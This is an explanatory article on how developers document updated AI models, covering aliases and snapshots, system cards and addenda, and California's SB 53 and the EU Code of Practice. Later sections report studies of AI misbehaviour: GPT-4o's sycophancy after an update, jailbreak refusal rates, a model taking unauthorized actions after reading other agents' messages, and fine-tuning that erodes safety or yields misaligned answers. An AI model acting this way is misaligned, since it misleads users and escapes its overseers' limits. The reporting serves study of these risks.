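# Safety documentation for updated versions of deployed AI models

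## Model versions and the documents that describe them

Safety documentation for an AI model is the developer's public account of how it tested the model, which risks it found and which safeguards it built. Companies that make large language models (the programs behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini) usually publish the main document at launch. They then keep training the model while people use it, and from time to time they replace the old version with the retrained one, sometimes under the same name. Each time, the developer has to decide whether the published document still applies or needs to be supplemented or replaced, and what to tell the people who rely on the model.

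A version is any distinct state of a model that users can reach, whether or not its name has changed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of an update that went wrong, reports five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its May 2024 launch in ChatGPT. The model kept the same name throughout.

### How developers make an update

A language model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights in two stages. Pre-training, a long and expensive run over web text, computer code and other data, produces a base model. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves towards users.

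OpenAI describes its post-training as two steps. Engineers first fine-tune the base model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then they apply reinforcement learning. The model responds to prompts, a set of reward signals scores the responses, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The relative importance of each signal shapes the model's final behaviour.

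An update repeats this second stage. Teams work on many small adjustments to the training, often test each one separately, and then merge them into a single candidate, which the company evaluates for launch. Adjustments that look harmless alone can cause problems in combination. OpenAI's update of April 2025 combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Good test results for individual adjustments are therefore weak evidence of how the merged model will behave, and OpenAI also missed the problem when it tested the merged model.

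Post-training can also change safety results substantially. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) compares an early version of GPT-4o with the deployed version on requests to identify a person from a recording of their voice. OpenAI had post-trained the deployed version to refuse such requests. The early version correctly refused 83% of the time, and the deployed version 98%. On requests the model should have complied with, such as identifying the speaker of a famous quotation, the rate of correct responses rose from 70% to 83%. An update repeats this kind of training, so results measured on one version may not hold for the next.

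### Snapshots, aliases and redirects

Programmers use a model through an API, an interface to which their software sends requests. Each request includes a short string, called an identifier, that specifies the model. The identifier can work in three ways.

A snapshot is a version that the developer presents as fixed and gives its own identifier, usually a date. One example is `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, the version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated 29 September 2025. People have reason to use a snapshot if they need the model's behaviour to stay the same, because they have built a product on it or want to repeat an experiment.

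An alias is a model name that points to whichever version the developer currently chooses. The last example without its date, `claude-sonnet-4-5`, is an alias that resolves to the most recent dated snapshot of that model, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. Aliases can change targets often. OpenAI's *Changelog* has six entries between 5 May and 24 November 2026 for `chat-latest`, which follows the model that ChatGPT currently uses. Google pointed `gemini-flash-latest` to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May, so a program that used that name in both February and June reached two different models.

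If a developer offers both aliases and snapshot names, users can return to an older version by requesting its snapshot name. OpenAI released a new snapshot of `gpt-realtime-mini`, a small voice model, in December 2025 and moved the alias to it on 13 January 2026. It told anyone who needed the older behaviour to request `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06`. The history of an alias can be harder to find than its current target. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a user knew that `gpt-4o` pointed to `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` but wanted to know when it had started doing so.

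A redirect sends requests for one named version to a different version. On 8 October 2026 Google deprecated `gemini-3.7-flash`, which it had released eight weeks earlier, and began to route every request for it to `gemini-3.8-flash`. Technically this is close to moving an alias such as `gemini-flash-latest`, but a user who writes `gemini-3.7-flash` has reason to expect that specific version rather than one that changes over time. After a plain shutdown, by contrast, requests fail and the owner of the software notices. Google announced in February 2026 that it would shut down `gemini-3-pro-preview` on 9 March, but on that day it pointed the name to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`, so software that still used the old name kept running on a different model.

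An identifier's format does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic used undated names as aliases before the Claude 4.6 generation, but has since treated an undated name such as `claude-sonnet-4-6` as the snapshot itself. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-6 Astra* likewise lists the undated `gpt-6-astra` as that model's only snapshot. The terms providers use are not always reliable either. OpenAI's changelog calls `chat-latest` a snapshot, but the company keeps changing which model it points to, so it is an alias by the definition above.

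### Four kinds of change

When a user notices that a model behaves differently, the developer may have changed any of four things. It may have trained the model further, which changes the weights. It may have changed the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation. It may have kept the same weights but changed the tools or safeguards around them. Or it may have changed how it serves the model, through the systems that run the weights and deliver the output.

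Snapshot identifiers normally record changes to a model's weights and little else. Anthropic, for instance, commits to keeping the weights behind an existing identifier unchanged and to releasing an updated model under a new one. Aliases do not record weight changes.

The system prompt is the quickest thing to change. When OpenAI saw that its April 2025 update to GPT-4o had gone wrong, it first edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Within a few days, ChatGPT had run the updated model, the updated model with new instructions, and the older model again, all under the name GPT-4o.

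Tools and safeguards outside a model's weights matter to safety documentation because a developer's conclusions often rest on them. In testing, GPT-4o occasionally began to imitate the user's voice. The GPT-4o card rates the remaining risk as minimal, mainly because a classifier, a separate program, checks the generated audio and cuts it off when the voice departs from the approved ones. The card still lists unintended voice generation as a weakness of the model. If OpenAI removed the classifier, the conclusion that the risk is minimal would no longer follow, even though the weights would be the same.

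Whether an identifier records this third kind of change depends largely on how the developer packages it. In November 2026 OpenAI gave separate identifiers, including `gpt-6-astra-healthcare`, to existing models that it had paired with a harness (software that steers a model and its tools) for clinical questions. OpenAI's catalogue, *Models*, lists Daybreak Blue, an alias through which approved security specialists reach general-purpose models with safeguards suited to defensive work. In both cases OpenAI packages the different surroundings as a separate product. Anthropic's safety classifiers, by contrast, are part of the infrastructure that can change while the identifier stays the same.

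Some changes to how a model is served do not affect its answers, while others do. On 3 February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and stated that the weights were unchanged. By contrast, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. It advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations. The identifiers did not change, so image test results from those three days applied to a state that users could no longer access. Anthropic also names the request router and the sampling logic, which picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities, as parts that can change under a fixed identifier. It expects the differences to be minor.

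### What each document contains

A system card is the developer's public document on a model's testing, risks and safeguards. Some developers call it a "model card", as Anthropic does for Claude 3. *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) describes the models' intended and prohibited uses, how Anthropic trained them and on what data, and how it protects them from theft and tampering. Much of the rest reports test results, including assessments of catastrophic risk under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing increasingly capable models.

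OpenAI's card for GPT-4o describes each risk, the countermeasure and how well the countermeasure works when measured. It also reports assessments by third parties and evaluations under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which deals with severe dangers such as biological weapons. The card also covers red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. This involved more than 100 outside red teamers and ran in four phases between early March and late June 2024. The first groups tested early checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved during training, and only the last phase concentrated on final candidates. Even a card for a single release can therefore contain findings from several states of the model, some of which the public never used.

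An addendum is a shorter document that covers a new version and relies on an earlier system card for the rest. Anthropic published the Claude 3 card in March 2024 for three models: Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Its front page now lists two addenda, one from June 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one from October 2024 for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The card and its addenda cover six versions, two of which are named Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

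A release note is a short public notice of what changed in a product, usually without safety results. A changelog is a running list of dated entries for programmers. A typical entry in OpenAI's changelog has a label such as "Feature", "Update" or "Fix", the relevant identifiers and a few sentences of explanation. The two can describe the same update in different terms. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI used the ChatGPT release notes to announce an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, which kept its name. The changelog has an entry for the same day under `chat-latest`, which pointed to the latest Instant model in ChatGPT, and readers have to connect the two entries themselves.

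These documents also differ in how often they appear. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it described its safety testing in system cards for "big new launches". GPT-4o's five updates were smaller releases.

### One card, many versions

The system card descends from a proposal that already took versions into account. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recommended that every released machine learning model come with a record of one or two pages. The record would have nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations, and would break down performance by groups such as age, sex and skin type. The paper's two example cards describe a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments.

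In the first section of a model card, "Model Details", the developer should give the model's date and version and explain how that version differs from earlier ones. The date lets readers infer which techniques and data were likely to be available when the developer built the model. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the version information helps readers check whether they have the latest version, attach known bugs to the right version, and compare models.

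That works well as long as each model has its own name and card, but a name like GPT-4o covers many models. OpenAI's catalogue lists thirteen models with "4o" in their names. The GPT-4o that programmers request and the GPT-4o in ChatGPT have separate entries, and the second alone went through the five updates. The card is dated August 2024. Someone who consulted it in late April 2025 to learn how ChatGPT would treat a person in distress would have read about tests that OpenAI ran long before the version then in use existed.

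To tell whether a test result applies to the model answering today, a reader needs to know which version the developer tested and which version is now in use. A snapshot identifier in the card shows which version was tested. A programmer who requests that same snapshot knows that it is also the version in use. Someone who uses an alias has to check a changelog, and a ChatGPT user, who sees a product name but no identifier, depends on release notes. Even a careful reader can miss changes made outside the weights, because the identifier may stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues wanted people to be able to trace faults like the image bug in GPT-6 Sol to the right version, but that model had the same identifier before and after the fix.

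## What the law requires when a documented model is changed

California and the European Union both regulate what developers must document when they change a model that is already in use. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a "substantially modified version" of a very large model. The EU's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most capable models for as long as they offer those models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how. Neither system sets a measurable amount of change above which a developer must provide a new document.

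A hypothetical example shows how much this leaves open. A company with several billion dollars in annual revenue runs a chatbot on a model large enough for both laws to apply. Every month it repeats the post-training and replaces the old version with the new one, under the same name. Tests place the latest version in the same risk categories as the previous one for biological weapons, cyberattacks and the other severe dangers the company tracks. But the model now answers many questions about drug doses that the previous version declined, and it declines some requests for violent fiction that the previous version fulfilled.

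### Which developers and releases SB 53 covers

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes the original run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies afterwards, so updates alone can take a model over the threshold. For example, if the original run took 9.5 × 10^25 operations and each monthly update takes 10^24, the fifth update brings the total to exactly 10^26 and the sixth brings the model within the law.

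A frontier developer must publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition excludes access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so a company can send an update to outside testers without publishing a report. This exclusion is harder to apply when a company gives an update to a small share of its customers to see how they react. The company is evaluating the model, but those customers are also using it for their own purposes.

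### What the Californian report contains

The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on its use. A developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its published safety framework.

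Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The sycophancy that OpenAI found in GPT-4o in April 2025 would not ordinarily meet this definition.

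A complete report on the monthly update could therefore omit the one change that users would notice. The release date would be new, but most of the other basic items would probably be the same as last month's, and the risk summaries would cover the same categories. The list does not include a description of how the version differs from its predecessor, which Mitchell and colleagues' model cards would have included.

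Developers may publish the required information as part of a larger document, and the Act names system cards and model cards as examples. An addendum that relies on the original card for the languages or intended uses might not be enough, because the Act calls for a report "containing all of the following". Repeating those details in the addendum would take a few lines and remove the doubt.

### Who decides what is substantial

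"Substantially modified" is not among the twelve terms SB 53 defines, so large developers have to decide for themselves what it means. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which now contains the Act's publication duties, each of them must publish a frontier AI framework, a document on how it manages catastrophic risk. Among other things, the framework must describe how the company determines when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The Act does not rule out using a certain rise in a hacking score, using a certain amount of computing power spent on post-training, or having a committee decide each case. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), written shortly before the bill became law, notes that it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

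Once a large developer has published its criterion, it must follow it. If it loosens the criterion and the change to the framework is material, it must publish the new text with a justification within 30 days. These rules let outsiders check the developer's conduct against its published criterion, but they also reward vagueness, because a broken promise to use judgement is much harder to show than a broken promise to issue a report whenever a score rises by five points, which anyone with the score can see.

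California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, for a large frontier developer that fails to publish a compliant document or comply with its own framework. The same limit applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic report, but the penalty section does not mention them. They don't have to publish a framework either, so neither the statute nor a required framework defines "substantially modified" for them.

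Legislators had considered stronger enforcement, but they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, according to the Assembly committee's list of amendments. Without audits, outsiders may have no way to learn that a company considered an update and decided it was too small to report.

Whether the invented company owes a report for its monthly update depends on its framework. If the framework requires a report only when a risk category changes, the company owes none. If it requires one for any material change to safeguards, the company has to judge whether the change in refusals matters for catastrophic risk. Answers about drug doses and violent fiction probably don't. If the model had also begun to answer questions about cultivating dangerous viruses, a decision not to report would be much harder to defend.

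The Act also does not specify which version of "an existing frontier model" a modified version should be compared with. If the company compares each monthly update only with the previous month's version, twelve small changes may each fall short of substantial, even though together they make the December version behave very differently from the one in the last report. Comparing each update with the last documented version avoids this problem and better fits the purpose of the duty, since the public relies on the last report.

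Another California law, described in the legislative digest at the head of SB 53, requires a developer to post documentation about its training data before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians. A monthly update trained on new examples might therefore require new data documentation even if its risk results gave no reason for a new safety report.

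### When the EU treats an updated model as the same model

The EU rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can request information, demand access to a model or have it recalled.

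The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address whether retraining legally produces a new model. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), anything the original provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle and never makes a new model. This includes fine-tuning for a special purpose and work that someone else does on the provider's behalf. Freshfields, another law firm, reads the guidelines the same way. Its *EU AI Act unpacked 27* says the lifecycle begins with the first large pre-training run and continues through the model's development, sale and use, unless another actor modifies the model significantly.

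A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. This threshold doesn't apply to the original provider, which could use more than 10^25 operations on post-training and still have the same model.

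Because the company trained the model itself, every monthly version is legally the same model. No update is exempt from any requirement, since a provider's duties on systemic risk apply throughout the model's lifecycle. But the company keeps one set of documents up to date and does not have to start again each month.

### When a provider must update its Model Report

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to do that. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose harms could spread widely across the EU. Following the Code is not conclusive proof that a company complies with the AI Act, and companies may show compliance in other ways. But a company that signs the Code commits to much more specific steps than SB 53 requires.

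Before release, a signatory writes a Model Report, which must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification "has been materially undermined". These grounds include a material change in what the model can do, what it tends to do or which tools it can use, and the Code mentions further post-training as a possible cause. They also include new uses of the model, serious incidents or near misses, and better testing methods that cast doubt on the old results, so a report may need updating even if the model's weights have not changed.

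If a deliberate change to the model makes an update to the report necessary, the provider has to complete both the report and a full risk assessment before it offers the changed model in the EU. It can reuse the parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. If the provider instead discovers something that makes an update necessary, such as an incident, it should update the report within a reasonable time. The Code's test is whether the justification still holds, which a small update to one safeguard could undermine even though a large update to the model's writing style might not. Analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, say that providers do the assessment ahead of a "significant update" of an existing model, which is a fair summary as long as "significant" isn't taken to mean large.

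Providers also have to run lighter tests between full assessments. They define the trigger points for these tests in a general safety framework, for example by elapsed time, training compute or stage of development. The tests can be automated. If the results cause concern, the provider has to investigate further or carry out a full assessment. A company that updates its model every month could make each new candidate a trigger point. The Code lets the company decide this, but the company has to justify its choice.

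The monthly update's unchanged risk categories don't establish that its risks are unchanged. If the company assigns categories by what the model can do when testers push it to its limits, refusals don't affect the categories. They may well affect the justification, though, because the Code lists training a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a safety mitigation, and the Model Report has to compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks when testers draw out the model's full abilities. An update that weakens refusals can raise the risks with safeguards in place while the risks at full ability stay the same.

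The company should therefore check whether its justification relies on any refusals that have changed. The justification is unlikely to cite refusals about drug doses or violent fiction, and if it doesn't, the company can release the update without revising the report first. If it cites a 98% refusal rate on questions about pathogens and the new version refuses 80%, the company has to finish a new assessment and update the report before release. The Code gives no numerical threshold for "materially", so the company has to decide what the word means in cases between these two.

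### The six-month interval

Even without these triggers, a signatory has to give an updated Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for general-purpose models, at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. The signatory can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk it identified. The last exception depends on comparing the model with a reference model, using criteria in an appendix to the Code.

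The first exception is stricter than the ordinary trigger because it omits the word "materially" and so applies only if nothing has changed. A tendency to refuse certain requests is a propensity, so on a literal reading the invented company loses this exception with its first update that alters refusals, however harmless the change. The company could object that the Code also calls for every measure to be interpreted in light of its purpose, to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and that violent fiction has no bearing on that. The literal reading is safer for a company to follow, and two reports a year are not a heavy burden for a model that changes every month.

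Even so, a version that was available for four weeks between regular reports and met none of the ordinary triggers might never appear in any report. The Model Report has to describe the versions that the provider currently offers or is going to offer, including differences in their risks and safeguards. A company that replaces its model every month will have offered about six versions between one regular report and the next, and most of them will be gone when it writes the second. The updated report needs a changelog, but that records how and why the report itself changed.

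### What the public sees and what developers must keep

The AI Office receives far more than the public does. A signatory must give the Office access to its Model Report by the time the model is released, and to any update within five business days of approving the update internally. The signatory may take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report and the Office believes it is acting in good faith. The full report contains the system prompt, the topics on which the model should refuse requests, test scores compared across versions, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories can redact the report only where national security law requires it. If the invented company had to update its report, officials could see how the model's refusals had changed.

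Much less has to be made public. According to *AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial online edition of the Code, providers have to publish a summary of the Model Report and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary describes the risk results and safeguards at a high level, and the provider may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective. If the model is similarly safe or safer, the provider does not have to publish a summary. In California, by contrast, the report is public from the start. Under either system, a user may not be able to find out why the chatbot's answers about drug doses changed, because the Californian report does not have to mention the reason and the European one may be confidential.

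The rules on old documentation differ as well. EU signatories must draw up detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations, keep them up to date, and retain them for at least ten years after placing the model on the market. Since all of a provider's updates belong to the same model, the ten years seem to run from the original release. A provider might then need to keep documentation of an update made in the third year for only seven years. It is also unclear whether a company that keeps its documentation "up to date" by overwriting it must save the earlier text. The Code's separate Transparency chapter has a measure on drawing up and updating model documentation for providers of all general-purpose models, including less powerful ones, as the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes.

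Under SB 53's narrower rule, a developer that redacts a published document, for example to protect a trade secret, must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law's section on transparency reports does not require developers to leave an old report online after they publish a new one. A company could replace the old report with the new one at the same address, and readers who wanted to compare the two would need their own copy of the first.

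### Guidance from regulators

The Commission's guidelines deal with whether an updated model is the same model, but the provider still decides whether a particular update undermines a Model Report. California has started a review of some terms in SB 53, but it doesn't cover "substantially modified", the term that matters most for updates. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider each year whether lawmakers should change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It took public comments until the end of May 2026. The review could change how later fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold, because that rule is part of the definition of a frontier model.

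The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, their entry in California's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed none as filed. SB 53 does not assign any agency to define "substantially modified", so an authoritative definition would have to come from an amendment or from a court in a case brought by the Attorney General. Companies that operate in New York or Illinois also have to check their updates against New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, because a report that satisfies California's law does not automatically satisfy another state's.

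## Choosing between a new card, an addendum and a release note

Neither California nor the EU sets a numerical threshold for when an updated model needs a new document, so a company that has retrained a model has to choose what to publish. Developers have made quite different choices for similar updates.

The most extensive option is a new system card, such as OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which makes a new assessment of the models' severe risks. An addendum is less extensive. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* has eight pages, one of them on safety. A developer can also add an appendix to a card it has already published, as OpenAI did to describe two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI released new versions of both models under the same names and described them in a separate update, *GPT-6 Sol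 and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The least extensive option is a release note.

OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page shows cards, addenda and dated updates in a single list, without ranking them. The table below compares twelve updates.

| Date | Update | Document | How the developer described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Addendum to the Claude 3 card (Anthropic) | "An evolution" of the Claude 3 family |
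| April 2025 | GPT-4o, same name | Release note | System cards were for "big new launches" |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Addendum to the Claude 4 card | Too small a change to require a full assessment |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Addendum to the GPT-5 card (OpenAI) | "Next iteration", with largely the same safety measures |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Update to the GPT-5 card | Largely the same safety measures |
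| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Addendum to the GPT-5.2 card | A version of GPT-5.2 optimized for coding |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card (OpenAI) | An expansion of the GPT-6 family |
| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Its own system card (Anthropic (2026)) | A faster, cheaper complement to Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna, same names | Free-standing update (OpenAI) | "October 2026 update" |
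| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card | "A significant step up" from GPT-5.6 Terra |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Its own system card (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra trained for authorized security research |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Its own system card (OpenAI) | First released model rated High for AI self-improvement (Astra) |

### What the form follows

The form of the documentation does not always follow the size of the change. GPT-6.1 Terra does not have its own card, although OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*, presents it as a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Terra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, the share of tasks solved rose from 21.5% to 50.3%, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The model also moved to a higher risk category. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework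 has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model can reach Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human involvement. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Terra High in July 2026 and GPT-6.1 Terra Critical in October.

OpenAI nevertheless published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Its title suggests why a short form was workable. Astra, the company's most capable model at its September launch, had already reached Critical, and its card described the protections that OpenAI then kept for the new Terra. The new model was a big change from the older Terra, but it was also a cheaper model than Astra in a category that OpenAI had already documented. The size of an update therefore depends on which earlier card the developer chooses to attach it to.

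Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a similar case from two years earlier. It solved 64% of the problems in Anthropic's internal coding test, compared with 38% for Claude 3 Opus, previously the company's best model. Anthropic still wrote an addendum, because it saw the model as part of the Claude 3 family.

Version numbers don't predict the form either. GPT-5.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra received addenda, but GPT-6.2 received a full card. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an addendum, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 received its own card. The October versions of GPT-6 Sol and Luna had no new version number but still received a separate safety document.

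Whether an update comes with a product launch explains more about which document it gets. In 2026 OpenAI published two system cards for the GPT-5.6 family, one for a limited preview with a small group of partners on 26 June and one for the general release on 9 July. The risk ratings were the same in both. GPT-4o's updates, which arrived without a launch, got release notes. But a launch doesn't guarantee a card. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) describes two products with their own prices, one twenty times as expensive as the other. OpenAI covered both in an appendix.

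Specialized models show how loose the practice is. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes a version of GPT-6 Astra trained to find software flaws while staying within the targets a researcher is authorized to test. GPT-6 Cyber has its own card. For its life-sciences model, OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), although that document also has sections on biological, cyber and self-improvement risks and on safeguards.

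In these cases, OpenAI wrote a full card when one of its models was the first to reach a new risk category. GPT-6 Astra was its first model at Critical in cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the first it released at High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. These are only two examples, but they suggest that a new risk category may be enough to get a model a full card. Models also get full cards for other reasons. Anthropic wrote one for Claude Sonnet 5.5 even though it judged the model no more dangerous than its best one.

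The label is also a poor guide to how much detail a document contains. The 2024 addendum for Claude 3.5 Sonnet reports that the model stayed below Anthropic's thresholds in tests on weapons, hacking and autonomy, but gives no scores. The appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna, nominally a lesser document, has tables on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), teenage users, health answers and deception.

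The appendix is not self-contained. Readers have to go to the main text on Astra for the training data and full test descriptions, and to the GPT-5.6 card for the safeguards. Each update adds another document to read. OpenAI published an "Addendum to GPT-6 Luna System Card" on 29 October 2026, so someone who wants to understand Luna may have to consult the addendum, the update of 7 October, the Astra appendix, the Astra card and the GPT-5.6 card.

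### The case for lighter documents

The strongest practical argument against requiring a full card for every small update is that updates are frequent. OpenAI released new versions of GPT-6 Luna 15 days after the launch and documented another update 22 days after that. The outside red teaming for GPT-4o took almost four months, so a developer could not repeat it for every version on such a schedule. If a full card were required each time, the developer would have to delay improvements, including safety fixes, or produce cards mostly copied from the last one. Readers would then have to search a long document for the few new paragraphs.

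Developers also argue that the old card's description of safeguards still applies. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.1 addendum that the safety measures were "largely the same" as for GPT-5, and then gave updated test results. It took the same approach with GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which it gave the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 predecessors and the same High ratings for cyber and for biological and chemical risks. Describing the safeguards again would add no information, as long as the old card stays online and the safeguards haven't changed.

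Another argument is that tests on a stronger model put an upper limit on what a weaker one can do. Anthropic used this reasoning for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored lower than the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests. Opus 5.5 had not reached the company's higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy, so Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 5.5 had not either. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the company went further and used only automated tests of biological and chemical abilities, leaving out the trials with human experts and participants.

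This argument is sound if the weaker model is weaker in the relevant respects, but the gap between the models can be small. On Anthropic's capability index, which combines many tests into one score, Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12. An update that raised Sonnet's score by two points would put it above the model whose test results are supposed to set an upper bound on its risk. A model with a lower overall score can also be better at particular tasks. Haiku 5.5 is generally less capable than Claude Opus 5, but it did better on the part of a biology test where models predict the properties of RNA sequences. Anthropic investigated further and found that Haiku struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences.

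The argument is much weaker for behaviour than for ability. How well a model resists manipulation, or whether it stays within its instructions, doesn't rise or fall neatly with its capability. OpenAI's results for the GPT-6 family show this well:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused jailbreaks on high-risk biology | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Refused jailbreaks on cyberattacks | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
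| Took a specified unauthorized action after finding other agents' messages | 0% | 11% | 0% |

Astra is the most capable of the three, so its test results set a reasonable upper limit on how much Sol knows about biology, but not on how often Sol shares that knowledge. Sol behaved worse than Astra in all three rows. OpenAI found this because it ran the tests again instead of assuming that Sol would behave at least as well. Anthropic likewise notes that a less capable model can still act in ways its developer did not intend, and it tested both Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 for this separately.

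### How little training it takes to change behaviour

People who argue for lighter documents usually assume that a small amount of extra training makes a small difference. Researchers have been testing that assumption since 2023, mostly by fine-tuning a well-behaved model and measuring how its behaviour changes on subjects the training didn't cover.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model Llama 2 on 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning. They counted the answers that a GPT-4 judge gave the worst possible score. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of such answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after training on just ten harmful examples. The training cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's own service.

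Nobody would deliberately put those ten examples in a product update, so the result from ordinary data is more relevant. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of harmless instructions and answers, raised the rate of harmful answers from about 5% to over 30%. The training made the model more likely to follow instructions in general, including some it would previously have refused. Both models are now old, and developers have since put much more work into making refusals durable, so we can infer little about a 2026 model from the exact figures. But the result does show that data that looks harmless to a reader can still weaken a safeguard.

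In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't mention them. On a selected set of eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

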